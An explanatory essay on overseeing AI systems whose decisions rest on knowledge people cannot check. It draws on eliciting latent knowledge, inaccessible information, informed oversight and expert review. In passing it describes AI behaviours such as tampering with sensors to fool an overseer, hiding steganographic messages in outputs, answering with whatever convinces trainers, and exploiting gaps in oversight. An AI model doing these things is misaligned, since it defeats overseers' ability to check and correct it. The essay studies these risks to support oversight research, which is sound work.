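# Overseeing AI decisions that rest on knowledge humans cannot check

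## Decisions that an overseer cannot check

Overseeing an AI system means that people approve, reject or score what it proposes to do. The overseer may be one person or a whole institution, and may use any tools, including other AI systems. Oversight is fairly straightforward when the overseer knows at least as much about the matter as the system does. For example, a programmer can read twenty lines of code that a model has written and see whether they do what they should. Oversight becomes difficult when a model has picked up regularities in its domain that no person has derived or understood, and the only evidence for them is that they fit the data. The overseer must then rule on decisions that depend on something they do not know, and it is not obvious what would justify approval.

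In a 2018 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave the example of an AI system that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an argument about physics that nobody can follow. The overseer can approve the design and see whether it has good consequences, or refuse because they do not understand it. Christiano pointed out that by refusing, the overseer permanently gives up a large range of things that the AI could do.

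An overseer who approves the accelerator and waits to see whether it works could spend years and billions of dollars before learning that the argument was wrong. Refusing also has drawbacks. An overseer who rejects this design for being incomprehensible has to reject later ones for the same reason, including designs that would have worked, and risks losing ground to less cautious rivals (the problem of competitiveness). Christiano thought such choices could arise long before AI matches people across the board, because a system can be far ahead of every human in one domain and behind them in many others. According to the show notes from 80,000 Hours, OpenAI wanted in the long term to train AI systems to make decisions too complex for any human to grasp, without the risks of a complete loss of human oversight.

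Physicists have already faced a mild version of the accelerator case. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) used a computer search to design instruments like those of LIGO, the American observatory that detects tiny distortions of space with laser beams in four-kilometre arms. The program started from a pool of thousands of layouts and adjusted lasers, mirrors, beam splitters and distances to raise the simulated sensitivity, using about 1.5 million processor-hours. Fifty of the resulting designs beat LIGO Voyager, a planned next-generation detector, even after the physicists had tuned Voyager's settings for each frequency range. The largest gains in sensitivity were between 2.2-fold and 5.3-fold, depending on the range.

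Krenn and his co-authors later simplified three of the designs enough to explain in print how they work. For one of the three, they gave up half the sensitivity to get a simpler layout. Krenn and Champion (2026) write that such programs have found set-ups that no human physicist could find.

Still, this is a much easier case than Christiano's. People wrote the physics into the simulator, so anyone who trusts the simulator can test a strange design by running it, even if they don't understand why the design works. The test covers only the effects that the simulator includes. The main comparisons left out thermal noise, and when the physicists calculated it for the simplified designs, those with very short cavities had far too much, so they optimised the designs again with longer cavities. Krenn and colleagues expect the approach to succeed where there is an enormous space to search, a reliable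 and reasonably fast simulator, and a well-defined objective. In Christiano's example, nobody can follow the physics itself, and the overseer has no trusted simulator to test it with.

### Training, prediction and search

The way developers train a system allows it to arrive at a good design for which nobody has the reasons. A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units, and each connection between units has an adjustable strength, called its weight. Training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

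The usual method is gradient descent. Developers choose a loss, a number that is large when the model's outputs are far from the right answers and small when they are close. For each weight $w$ the training program works out how the loss $L$ would change if that weight rose slightly, and then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

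Here $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Take a model with a single weight that predicts $wx$, and one example in which $x$ is 2 and the right answer is 6. If $w$ starts at 1, the prediction is 2 and the squared error is 16. With $\eta$ at 0.05, one step takes $w$ to 1.8, the next takes it to 2.28, and after ten steps it is within about a hundredth of 3, where the prediction is correct. The program gets there without being told why the weight should be 3. A modern general-purpose model goes through the same kind of adjustment, with billions of weights and billions or trillions of examples, until its weights fit the data. Those weights encode familiar things such as grammar, and they may also encode regularities that no person has noticed. In this section, saying that a model "knows" something means only that its outputs depend on it in the right way.

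A predictor is a model that developers train to forecast what an observer will see if someone takes a given action, based on the observations so far. Training needs no expert to supply the right answers, because the program compares each forecast with what the sensors later showed and adjusts the model's weights. In a modest real example from detector design, a network forecasts how a design will perform so that a search need not run a slow optical simulation for every candidate. According to *Graph Neural Networks for Interferometer Simulations* (2025), even a rough forecast would help, because it would let the search discard large families of poor designs quickly.

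A planner puts a predictor to use. It goes through many possible actions, runs the predictor on each, scores the forecasts and picks the action whose forecast scores best. In symbols, with $o$ for the observations so far, $P$ for the predictor and $S$ for the score, it chooses

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \, S\big(P(o, a)\big)$$

The planner scores an action $a$ only by the outcome it predicts for $a$. Whether anyone understands the action doesn't affect its score, so a planner with a good predictor will choose incomprehensible actions whenever their predicted outcomes score highest.

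Reinforcement learning can produce a similar result without an explicit search. The system acts, the action receives a score (the reward), and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. The score may come from human raters or, for tasks with definite right answers such as mathematics and code, from a check of correctness; Bengio and colleagues describe both. Training favours whatever raises the score. It will favour designs with easily followed reasons if those are the designs raters mark highly. When the score depends on measured results, training favours whatever produces good measurements, and the overseer may never learn how it does so.

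### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), combines these parts in a toy case. The SmartVault is a building that protects a diamond from theft. Its many sensors and actuators (the devices that move, lock or close things) can together stop even a sophisticated robbery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to work the actuators, and so builds an AI system to operate them.

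The core of the system is a predictor that takes in the camera's stream of images and a possible sequence of actuator movements, then predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries out that sequence. Some sequences are simple enough for a person to follow from start to finish, such as closing a door in front of a thief, but many are far too complicated. People can still judge in every case whether the predicted video ends with the diamond on its pedestal.

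Human judgment would be too slow to steer the search directly. Even a vault with only ten on-off actuators, each set six times, allows about $10^{18}$ sequences. So the designers collect human verdicts on a limited number of predicted videos and train another model to imitate those verdicts. The planner then searches for a sequence whose predicted video this model rates highly, and the vault carries out that sequence.

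Christiano and his co-authors make two simplifications. Their vault commits to all its actions at once, whereas a realistic one would act, observe the result and plan again. They also let the reader imagine that it searches every sequence of actions by brute force, but a practical system would use learned shortcuts to decide which sequences to consider. They argue that neither simplification changes the basic picture. This seems right for oversight, because the owner of a more realistic vault would still be approving plans they cannot follow.

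The SmartVault's owner assesses only a forecast of what one camera will show, not the action sequence itself. The owner has to infer from that forecast what has actually happened to the diamond (the ground truth), and a plan that tampered with the camera could make the forecast an unreliable guide. In the accelerator example, the design corresponds to the action sequence, and a forecast of the finished machine's readings corresponds to the forecast of the video.

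### Too many, too slow, or too little knowledge

Decisions can also go unchecked because there are too many of them, even if the overseer could judge each one. No staff of reviewers could keep up with a system that makes a million decisions a day, but sampling solves much of this problem. The overseer picks decisions at random, scores them carefully and trains the system on the scores. As long as the system cannot predict which decisions will be reviewed, the training affects all of them. If a careful check costs ten times as much as the decision itself, checking one decision in a hundred adds only 10 per cent to the total cost. Sampling protects less well where one bad decision could be a catastrophe, because that decision will probably fall outside the sample.

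Checking may also take too long. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the physicist Anthony Aguirre imagined a person who runs a thousand times faster than whoever is supposed to control him. An hour for the overseer would be almost six weeks for him. Aguirre thought that control would be quite hard even if the fast worker wanted to be a good employee, because he would wait hours or days for each small piece of feedback. Waiting is a disadvantage, perhaps a ruinous one in a competitive setting, but it gives the overseer time to consider each answer properly.

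Neither sampling nor waiting helps an overseer who lacks the relevant knowledge. A rough test for this is to give the overseer a single decision, with no deadline and every tool they have. If they can then tell whether the decision is good, the obstacle was the number of decisions or a lack of time. Otherwise, the obstacle is a lack of knowledge, as it is for the people looking at the accelerator design. The test is less clear in some cases. A physicist with fifty years to spare might rediscover whatever lies behind the design, but no design review allows that long. And some of what a model has learned may have no derivation to rediscover, only a very large body of data that it fits. Some of this may be what Christiano calls inaccessible information, which training cannot reliably make the model report.

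### Reasons, results and the model's own report

An overseer who lacks the knowledge behind a decision might still approve it based on the reasons for it, its results or the model's report of its own knowledge. The sections below discuss these in order.

To approve a decision based on its reasons, the overseer, or experts acting for the overseer, must understand why it is good. In the accelerator example, physicists would have to turn the inscrutable argument into one they can follow, perhaps with help from other AI systems, or extract what the model has learned in a form people can read. Christiano leaned toward this approach in the 2018 interview. He wanted people to reward a decision because they understand why it is good, and he saw serious safety concerns in the common practice of picking a simple consequence, such as a company's profit, and rewarding whatever raises it.

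That practice is one form of approval based on results. The overseer relies on a track record, measured outcomes or, in the vault case, a forecast of what the camera will show, instead of asking why a decision should work. The fifty detector designs qualified because they scored better than Voyager in a simulator that physicists already trusted. Any explanations came later.

Asking the model is the least familiar of the three. Christiano and colleagues observe that a predictor which correctly forecasts the video after a long, complicated sequence of actions must, in some sense, have worked out what happens in the room. So the owner might ask it whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. Anyone can understand the question and the answer without following the actuators. But a system will answer "yes" or "no" to almost any question, so the owner needs some reason to think that the reporter,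 the part trained to answer, draws on what the predictor has worked out about the room.

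## Knowledge that only data supports

People, too, accept some claims only because they fit what has happened so far. Physicists inferred that electrons exist from the behaviour of larger objects, and sometimes the only reason to believe a theory is that its predictions have been accurate. Christiano made this comparison in 2020, but scientific theories did not worry him much because they are usually extremely simple. He was more worried about intuition. Someone who senses that a piece of code will be hard to maintain, or that one tower of cards is steadier than another, can often defend the judgment only by saying that it comes from a large body of intuitions, built up over many years, that have mostly turned out right.

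A rough count shows part of what simplicity buys. Suppose that writing a rule down takes $k$ yes-or-no choices, so that at most $2^k$ such rules exist. Suppose also that a wrong rule gets each yes-or-no observation right half the time, by luck. After $N$ independent observations, the expected number of wrong rules that still fit is at most

$$2^k \times 2^{-N} = 2^{k-N}$$

With 20 choices and 40 observations this comes to about 0.000001, so a rule that short is unlikely to fit all forty by luck. The same calculation can't rule out luck for a network with billions of weights, which has so many possible settings that some wrong ones will fit almost any set of examples. Its developers have to test it on cases they kept out of training, and success there is evidence mainly that it will work on similar cases. A short theory also lets people predict what should happen in situations nobody has observed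 yet, and then check those predictions.

Knowledge is supported only by data when a model has learned it and the overseer's only reason to believe it is that it fits observations. A lucky guess doesn't count. Whether knowledge fits this definition depends on who the overseer is and when they ask. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years on the evidence that it worked, before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 how it acts on the body. There are also degrees, since an overseer may understand part of a mechanism and take the rest on trust. The definition leaves open whether the overseer can check the model's claims, which is the subject of Christiano's notion of inaccessible information.

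### Accessible and inaccessible information

To predict accurately what Alice will say next, a model may build a detailed picture of her thoughts, since her thoughts cause her remarks. People can check its predictions against what she says, but they can't compare its picture with her actual thoughts, and the model outputs only predicted remarks. Christiano calls what Alice will say accessible information and what she is thinking inaccessible information.

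His definition rests on two mechanisms. Under direct checking, information is accessible if the overseer can check it with the help of other accessible information. Under transfer, if the simplest model that provides some accessible information also provides something further, the further information is accessible too. Accessible information is then the smallest set closed under both mechanisms, and everything else is inaccessible. "Closed" means that neither mechanism, applied to members of the set, ever leads outside it. One can build the set up in rounds:

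$$A_0 = \varnothing, \qquad A_{n+1} = A_n \cup C(A_n) \cup T(A_n)$$

Here $C(A_n)$ is everything the overseer can check with the help of $A_n$, and $T(A_n)$ is everything that comes from $A_n$ by transfer. The first round admits whatever the overseer can check unaided. Information is accessible if it enters in some round. The word "smallest" excludes claims that can be checked only by relying on each other. For example, if the overseer could check Alice's mood only given her thoughts, and her thoughts only given her mood, neither would ever enter.

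A claim about what Alice will say enters in the first round. A claim about what she would do in some other situation can also enter if experimenters can create that situation, because randomised trials then give a probabilistic check. Experimenters cannot test what she would do if she had grown up in another century. Claims can be more or less checkable, but Christiano simplifies by asking whether anyone can test the claim even once during training.

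People cannot directly check what a model says about Alice's thoughts, so the model would have to learn to report them by transfer, which Christiano thinks unlikely. A model that predicts her speech may already compute almost everything needed to represent her thoughts. But describing them in words people understand would take extra machinery that doesn't help predict speech, so the simplest model will lack it. The overseer can still learn something indirectly by asking the model what Alice would say under various conditions. The diamond in the SmartVault of Christiano and colleagues presents much the same problem when a plan may have interfered with the camera, because the predictor may represent where the diamond is, but it outputs video.

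Christiano said he didn't know whether long-term predictions are accessible. A model trained to predict the next minute, hour and day might also predict the next month or year, most plausibly if the simplest model that does the training task is an accurate physical simulation, but he called such transfer "kind of dicey".

A commenter on Christiano's post raised a general problem with transfer. The simplest model that answers checkable questions correctly could answer the rest falsely, for instance because it has learned to give whatever answers its trainers would find most convincing (Christiano's "instrumental policy"). Christiano replied that he counts only correct transfer. Neptune's weight is accessible if the model comes to report it correctly, or at least if its answers are real evidence about it, but not if the model simply answers "100 kilograms".

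He admitted that this is hard to state formally and offered a sketch. Suppose someone finds a way to encode questions, and consider the simplest rule that maps every encoded accessible question to its true answer. A further question is also accessible if the same rule maps it to its true answer. The commenter accepted the clarification but doubted that it helps, because an overseer with no independent reason to trust the transfer must treat everything they get from it as suspect, including the parts that are right.

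For oversight, the commenter seems to be right. Christiano defines accessible information by what training would produce, but a person who has to approve a plan may be unable to tell a correct answer obtained by transfer from an incorrect one. An overseer can therefore use only part of the information Christiano calls accessible, namely what they can check and what comes by transfer when they have separate evidence that the transfer worked.

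Christiano thought inaccessible information matters because people care about much that they can't check, such as whether a plan will leave them in a strong position next year or whether someone is manipulating them. He also expected that those who can plan with such information will outcompete those who can't. To direct AI systems towards human flourishing, people need access to that particular quantity, whereas a dangerous system can pursue any accessible long-term goal that gaining influence would serve.

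### Knowing what the system knows

Researchers had already described the overseer's side of this problem as informed oversight, which requires the overseer to know whatever the system knows that bears on how good its action is. In Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an online encyclopedia entry from 2016, a weaker system proposes an action $y$ and a stronger overseer rewards it with a score $B(y)$. The overseer wants the system to maximise the action's real value, $U(y)$. Maximising the score achieves this only if $B(y)$ is, as far as the system can tell, an efficient estimate of $U(y)$, meaning that it has no errors that the system could predict. If the system can predict that the overseer will overrate an action, the reward pushes it towards that action. This can happen even when the overseer is smarter, because the system may have thought of something that the overseer did not.

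Suppose the system solves a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions and hands over only part of its grid. The overseer wants to know whether the fragment belongs to some complete solution. They can solve the puzzle too, but most of their solutions don't match the fragment, so they learn little about whether it is valid. In Arbital's other main example, the overseer wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. If they cannot detect hidden messages, they have to give every cat picture the same score, so the system has no incentive to leave messages out.

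The Sudoku case is easy to fix by rewarding the system for showing the complete grid. The cat pictures are harder, because a message in a picture proves that the picture is bad, but no comparably short proof shows that a picture is clean. Knowledge justified only by data also lacks a simple remedy. The system has no completed grid to show, and the best support it could give for its action may be all the examples it learned from.

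Informed oversight doesn't require the overseer to retrace everything the system did. Someone who uses a computer to fit a straight line to data skips a lot of arithmetic, but the fitted line probably contains no knowledge that they lack. With a large network, the overseer could search the training data for the patterns the network learned. Christiano pointed out, though, that an explicit search like this isn't obviously guaranteed to recover everything that gradient descent found.

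In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano tried to define an overseer for whom this gap does not exist. He calls a question-answering system, which might be a group of people with AI assistance, *ascription universal* if it is better informed than any simpler computation. In practice, he hoped for an overseer with a few times the computation's resources. The overseer's beliefs are whatever it answers when asked. A computation may have no way to answer questions, so Christiano allows any reasonable method of ascribing beliefs to it. For example, one can assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer from its moves how highly it values a pawn. The method must not work out the answers itself, so it cannot credit a program that prints "yes" to everything with knowing that Fermat's Last Theorem is true.

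"Better informed" cannot mean more accurate on every question, because even learning a true fact can move some beliefs in the wrong direction. Christiano therefore defines it from the standpoint of an observer with expectations $\mathbb{E}$. The overseer's beliefs $\mathbb{E}^1$ dominate the computation's beliefs $\mathbb{E}^2$ if, for every bounded quantity $X$ and every suitably simple fact $\Phi$ about the two sets of beliefs,

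$$\mathbb{E}\big[X \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1,\mathbb{E}^2)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}^1[X] \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1,\mathbb{E}^2)\big]$$

Suppose the overseer puts the chance of rain at 70 per cent, the computation gives 20 per cent, and the observer learns both figures. If the overseer dominates, the observer also puts the chance at 70 per cent. The computation's lower figure makes no difference, because the observer assumes the overseer has already taken into account anything useful in the computation.

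This standard is demanding because the overseer must know every fact that the observer knows. It is also weak in one respect, since it depends on what the observer trusts, and an observer can be wrong to trust an overseer. Christiano accepted this limitation because he thought a method that removes the reasons for expecting a disaster has dealt with the original worry, even if a disaster remains possible. In *Nuances with ascription universality*, Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, described a further gap in the definition. Training might search for a harmful strategy and store the result as a table of responses. Nobody would ascribe beliefs about the strategy to the table, so the overseer also has to match the beliefs of the process that produced it.

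### Which reasoning is hard to match

According to Christiano, an overseer should match methods they don't understand, rather than ignore them, because some of these methods work. For example, a computation might search through simple programs for one that labels a set of photographs correctly, then run it on a new photograph. If the program reacts to a certain curve that usually appears in pictures of dogs, its success on the earlier photographs is evidence for what it implies about the new one, and an overseer who disregards that evidence lacks information that the program uses.

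How hard it is to match such a program depends on how it reasons. Some programs deduce conclusions from premises, one of which might be that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. An overseer who has the training data can follow the deductions and see that the premises make the data probable. By Bayes' rule, this is evidence for the premises. The overseer can then accept them and draw the same conclusions as the program.

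Other programs simulate a physical situation. A simulation of every atom in a room would represent the people in it only as collections of atoms. To learn about the people, the overseer would need what Christiano calls a bridging hypothesis, an account of how facts about atoms correspond to facts about people. The overseer could search for one that explains what they already know about the people in the room. Christiano hoped this search would not be much harder than finding the simulation.

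He gives "alien reasoning" the most space. His example is a program that forecasts whether the stock market will rise today. It fills in a square table, where the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is meant to be the probability that statements $i$ and $j$ are both true. The entries must satisfy certain constraints. For example, if statement $i$ is certain, the probability that $i$ and $j$ are both true must equal the probability of $j$ alone. Among the tables that satisfy the constraints, the program picks the one with the largest determinant (a single number calculated from all the entries) and takes its forecast from the top left entry.

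An argument exists for why such a table should tend to contain accurate probabilities, but Christiano doubted that an overseer could use it. The argument might be much harder to find than the program, and a comprehensible version might be far longer than the program. He also expected some good strategies to have no clean argument behind them. The overseer would then have to rely on the program's success, from which it is easy to infer that the program forecasts well but hard to work out what the table's other entries mean and whether to believe them. Christiano suggested that a careful Bayesian might favour a reading of the table that explains both why the constraints hold and why the forecasts succeed. He described this discussion as speculative.

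A program might also design another program and use it with little testing. This troubled him less, because an overseer who understands the first program's reasons for trusting its design can adopt those reasons. He was much more worried about opaque computations that "just work", whose knowledge only data supports. Neither the definition of universality nor his sketch of a Bayesian overseer shows how real people could match them.

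### Long computations, tacit skill and secrets

Philosophers of science discuss a related idea, epistemic opacity, which Paul Humphreys introduced in work on computer simulation. Under his 2009 definition, a process is opaque to a person at a given time if they don't know all of its epistemically relevant elements, and essentially opaque if the person's own nature prevents them from knowing all of these elements. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that Humphreys doesn't make clear which elements are relevant. If the elements are large, such as the calculation of the whole climate on a certain date, scientists can inspect their results and the simulation no longer looks opaque, but if they are as small as a single addition, they may not be relevant. Durán and Formanek deal with this in *Grounds for trust* (2019) by defining opacity in terms of justification, so that a process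 is opaque to a person who cannot access and survey all the steps that justify its output.

A climate simulation is opaque in this sense because it involves too many calculations for anyone to check by hand. But scientists wrote its main equations and have physical reasons for them, apart from the simulation's fit to past weather. Before 1971, anyone could understand the claim "aspirin relieves pain", but only data supported it, because nobody could explain why it was true. Being opaque is therefore different from resting only on data.

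Trained networks often combine the two conditions. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that the training procedure is transparent enough for beginners to write their own versions in class, and places the opacity in the trained network. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that the learning process is opaque too, even to designers with full access to it. Both can be right, because a person can know how each weight changes at each step without understanding why the network ends up with the abilities it has.

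Humphreys later described deep networks as representationally opaque, which comes closer to knowledge justified only by data. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) explains that the features a network constructs may not correspond to anything with a clear meaning for scientists in the field. An overseer then has trouble relating those features to anything they have independent reasons to believe. They may still have independent reasons to believe the network's answers. For example, an overseer who can't interpret the weights of a network trained to multiply can still check its answers by doing the multiplication themselves.

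Human skill can also be hard to explain. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that people know more than they can tell. In his example, a cyclist stays upright by steering into each fall but cannot state the rule relating the curve to the speed and the angle of lean. Physicists can derive that rule from mechanics, so the cyclist's method has support beyond a record of rides without a fall. Polanyi was concerned with what people can put into words, but an overseer needs reasons to believe a regularity, and stating it may not supply any. A model could report that patients with a certain pattern of blood results recover faster on one drug than on another, and the overseer might fully understand the report but have only the data as grounds for believing it.

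Some human hunches rest only on experience, as Christiano's examples suggest. But someone who relies on a colleague's hunch usually knows something about how people acquire good judgment and where it tends to fail. They know less about how a new kind of model learns and where it tends to fail.

An overseer's ignorance also doesn't imply that the system is hiding anything. In the steganography example, an honest system could mention the secret message, but the model that predicts Alice's remarks has no such secret. Its developers couldn't reward correct reports of her thoughts because they could never tell which reports were correct. Honesty wouldn't let overseers check the accelerator design either, if the most candid explanation available is an argument that no physicist can follow. These gaps exist even when a system isn't trying to deceive its overseer, though a deceptive system could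 exploit them.

### Two questions to ask of a claim

To help classify a claim, an overseer can ask whether they can check it in time for the decision and whether they can understand the reasons for it.

| Claim | Can the overseer check it in time? | Can the overseer understand the reasons? |
|---|---|---|
| The shape of a protein, as predicted by AlphaFold | Usually, by laboratory measurement | In part |
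| A patient's sex, read from a retinal photograph | Yes, from the patient's records | Hardly at all |
| A theorem with an unreadable proof that a computer has verified | Yes, by running the verifier | Only the rules for each step |
| A learned model's forecast for thirty years ahead | No | No |

AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Biologists can test a prediction by determining the structure with X-rays or an electron microscope, though this may take months. In a blind contest in 2020, entrants predicted the structures of proteins that laboratories had worked out but not yet published, and AlphaFold came close to the measured shape for most of them. AlphaFold partly uses evidence that biologists understand. If two amino acids tend to change together across related species, they probably touch in the folded protein.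 But nobody can follow how the network gets from such comparisons to the position of every atom.

A biologist who needs a particular protein structure can measure it, or might accept the prediction because of AlphaFold's track record. Reliabilists would allow this, because they hold that a reliable process can justify a belief even if nobody can trace its steps. *Beyond transparency* (2025) applies this view to algorithms.

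Retinal photographs are a purer case than AlphaFold. Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported in 2018 that a network trained on images from nearly 285,000 patients could predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye. Given one photograph of a man's eye and one of a woman's, neither from a patient in the training data, the network would rate the man's as more likely to be male about 97 times in 100. Eye specialists could not do this and had not known that the photographs contained the information. Biologists knew before AlphaFold that a protein's sequence largely determines its shape, whereas the evidence that retinal photographs contain information about sex was the network's success in predicting it.

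The lack of reasons did little harm, because the answer was already in the patients' records. The same researchers also trained a network to forecast which patients would suffer a major cardiac event, such as a heart attack, within five years. This network was much less accurate, ranking a pair of patients correctly about 70 times in 100. Researchers can check such forecasts against old records, but a doctor who has to treat a patient today cannot wait five years to see whether the forecast is right.

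In the table, the verified proof has nearly the same answers as the photograph, but its support is of a different kind. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. As Beisbart recounts, Appel and Haken proved it with a computer that examined more than a thousand configurations, too many for a person to check by hand in a reasonable time. A computer has since verified a complete formal proof. People who trust the result do so because each step follows by rules that people understand, not because a long run of maps turned out to need only four colours. Christiano makes the same point in *Towards formalizing universality* about an automated mathematician whose proofs must pass a checker. Experience supports some background assumptions, such as that the computer works, but the theorem does not rest on the program's track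 record. Machine-checked proofs can therefore replace some of the expert review when people can state exactly what they want proved.

If a climate simulation predicts that the sea will rise by 44 centimetres in thirty years, an overseer could understand in outline why warmer water expands and ice melts, even if they can't follow the calculation. If the forecast comes from a network that has only done well at predicting days, months and years ahead, the overseer has to trust that its skill carries over to thirty years. They could train a similar network on old data and see how its forecasts turned out, but a hundred and fifty years of records contain only five separate thirty-year periods, and the world changed a great deal between the first and the last. When the forecast concerns the effects of a plan the same system proposed, the overseer must also approve or reject the plan about thirty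 years before anyone can check the forecast.

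## Why expert review falls behind

When a decision is too technical for the person responsible for it, that person usually asks experts. Referees read a paper before a journal publishes it, and engineers check the design of a bridge before a city builds it. The overseer of an AI system could do the same, approving a plan only after people who know the field have assessed the reasons for it. The argument that such review will fall behind has five premises:

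1. Models gain knowledge of a domain through training.
2. People gain it through study and experiment.
3. Nothing makes the two cost the same, so in some domains models may learn things long before people do.
4. Reviewers cannot assess a decision that turns on knowledge they lack.
5. Whoever waits for review loses ground to whoever does not.

If all five premises hold, an overseer in one of those domains must either approve plans that nobody on the panel understands or run a system that does worse than its rivals. Few people would deny that models learn by training and people by study, but the other premises are open to dispute.

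### Gradient descent and science

Christiano and colleagues summarize the premise about effort in a slogan, "gradient descent is more efficient than science". By science they mean all the ordinary ways people improve their understanding of the world, from reading a book to running an experiment. Suppose the owner of the SmartVault tries to learn whatever the vault's predictor has learned. People revise their beliefs in steps they can follow, such as accepting an argument or seeing the result of a test. The small weight changes of gradient descent don't correspond to such steps, so there is no reason to expect both processes to reach the same knowledge with the same effort. Either could take less effort, depending on what there is to learn.

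Christiano and his co-authors use protein folding as an example. One developer trains a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, and another trains a model that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. They find it very plausible that the explaining model would cost significantly more. One likely reason is that a program can score a predicted shape against a measured one, but a person has to judge an explanation. If large predictive networks became the best way to do biology, people might know nothing about them except that their predictions come true.

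AI can speed up science too, but that may not be enough for expert review to keep up. Christiano and colleagues already assume that developers have AI assistants that do science and honestly describe what they find, setting aside whether methods such as debate or amplification could produce them. Their concern is the extra computation, because they want a safe system to need only a little more than an unsafe one. If teaching people what a predictor knows took ten times the computation of training it, an overseer who required that teaching would need eleven times as much computation as a rival who skipped it. Better assistants would help only if they reduced the computation needed for explanation relative to prediction, and the same advances in AI are likely to reduce the computation needed for prediction as well.

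Christiano and colleagues say only that the premise looks plausible. In a footnote, they allow that someone might show that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can, which would undermine their argument. They offer the protein comparison as an intuition and give no figures for the resources either approach would need. Because they want a training strategy that works even in the worst case, one coherent story in which a strategy fails is enough for them to reject it. Their argument therefore describes one way review could fall behind, but includes no estimate of how likely that is.

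They even think scientists might work out one kind of knowledge with fewer resources than gradient descent would need. This could happen if a model came to represent the world in terms of some deeper physics, as people once learned to see solid objects as collections of atoms. They are much more worried about messy knowledge that has no short description, and the premise does seem most convincing for that kind. A network that predicts a patient's sex from a retinal photograph may be using thousands of slight regularities, and scientists can't find a compact theory faster if none exists.

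### Too many decisions or too little knowledge

Experts can also fall behind because there is too much to read. Two invented examples show how different this is from lacking the knowledge.

The first is an illustration of volume. A laboratory's AI systems double their output every four months, and the laboratory doubles its review panel every year. At the start the panel reviews everything. A year later there is eight times as much output and twice as much reviewing, so the panel covers 25 per cent. After $t$ months the reviewed share is

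$$\frac{2^{t/12}}{2^{t/4}} = 2^{-t/6}$$

The share of AI decisions that the laboratory can review halves every six months, falling to about 6 per cent after two years. The laboratory knows that hiring more reviewers would solve this problem, though it would be expensive. With four times as many reviewers at the end of the first year, it could again review everything.

The second is an illustration of ignorance. A plan contains a flaw, and each reviewer has a probability of 0.2 of spotting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of $n$ reviewers spots it is

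$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^n$$

If one reviewer has a 20 per cent chance of finding a flaw, ten reviewers working independently have an 89 per cent chance. But if seeing the flaw takes a concept that none of them has, each reviewer's chance is zero, and ten do no better than one. If half of all flaws are of this kind, ten reviewers catch about 45 per cent of flaws, and a panel of any size catches at most half.

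A laboratory with too few reviewers can count the work that nobody has read. But a panel that lacks a concept it needs to judge a plan may not notice that anything is wrong, because reviewers who see no flaw will approve the plan even if it has one. Adding people with different training helps if one of them has the concept, but not if only the model does.

### Checking and finding

Checking an answer often takes much less knowledge than finding it, which is a good objection to the premise that reviewers can't assess what they don't know. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 is tedious, but anyone can confirm that 83 and 97 do. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a workshop talk he gave while at OpenAI, called this a general principle that holds across many domains. Computer scientists believe some problems are far harder to solve than their solutions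 are to verify. Sports fans can tell who is winning without being able to play, and people can choose a smartphone they like without being able to build one.

Leike's main example was a large body of code written by a model. Reviewers are bad at finding all the bugs in code, whoever wrote it. But if a second model points to a line and supplies an input that makes the program fail there, a programmer can confirm the bug fairly easily. With similar help, a panel might be able to judge a plan that none of its members could have devised.

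In the same talk, Leike also explained why this would not be enough. As AI improves, it takes on harder tasks, but people do not get better at evaluating them. Checking an answer can then be too hard for people to do reliably, even if it is easier than finding one. He expected training on human ratings to start failing at that point. He accepted that there are exceptions to his principle that checking is easier than finding, some of them in cryptography, and doubted that anyone has a good system for telling whether an economic policy is sound.

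Several of his examples are also checks on results. A spectator who sees checkmate knows who won but may not know why the winning strategy worked. Expert reviewers are supposed to assess the reasons before anyone acts, so they need something to examine, such as the two factors of 8,051 or the input that crashes the program. If the model's knowledge rests only on data, they may have nothing like this to examine. The panel could run the model on old cases and count its successes, but it would then be relying on the model's track record instead of assessing its reasons.

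### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematics should be the most favourable field for Leike's principle, because a complete proof contains everything needed to check it. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI said the model took about 88 hours to develop the solution, and that writing it in Lean and verifying it took another 17. By those figures, writing and verifying the proof in Lean took about a fifth as long as developing the solution.

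On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, produced largely by the same model. They cover 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42 per cent of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

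Human experts have to check the rest, and they have struggled. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected two related papers. It also revised 14 others, according to Mint. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reported that his concern was with the proofs not yet verified in Lean. OpenAI had recognised the difficulty months earlier, when it wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that, for the same kind of research-level problem, correctness "is hard to establish without expert review".

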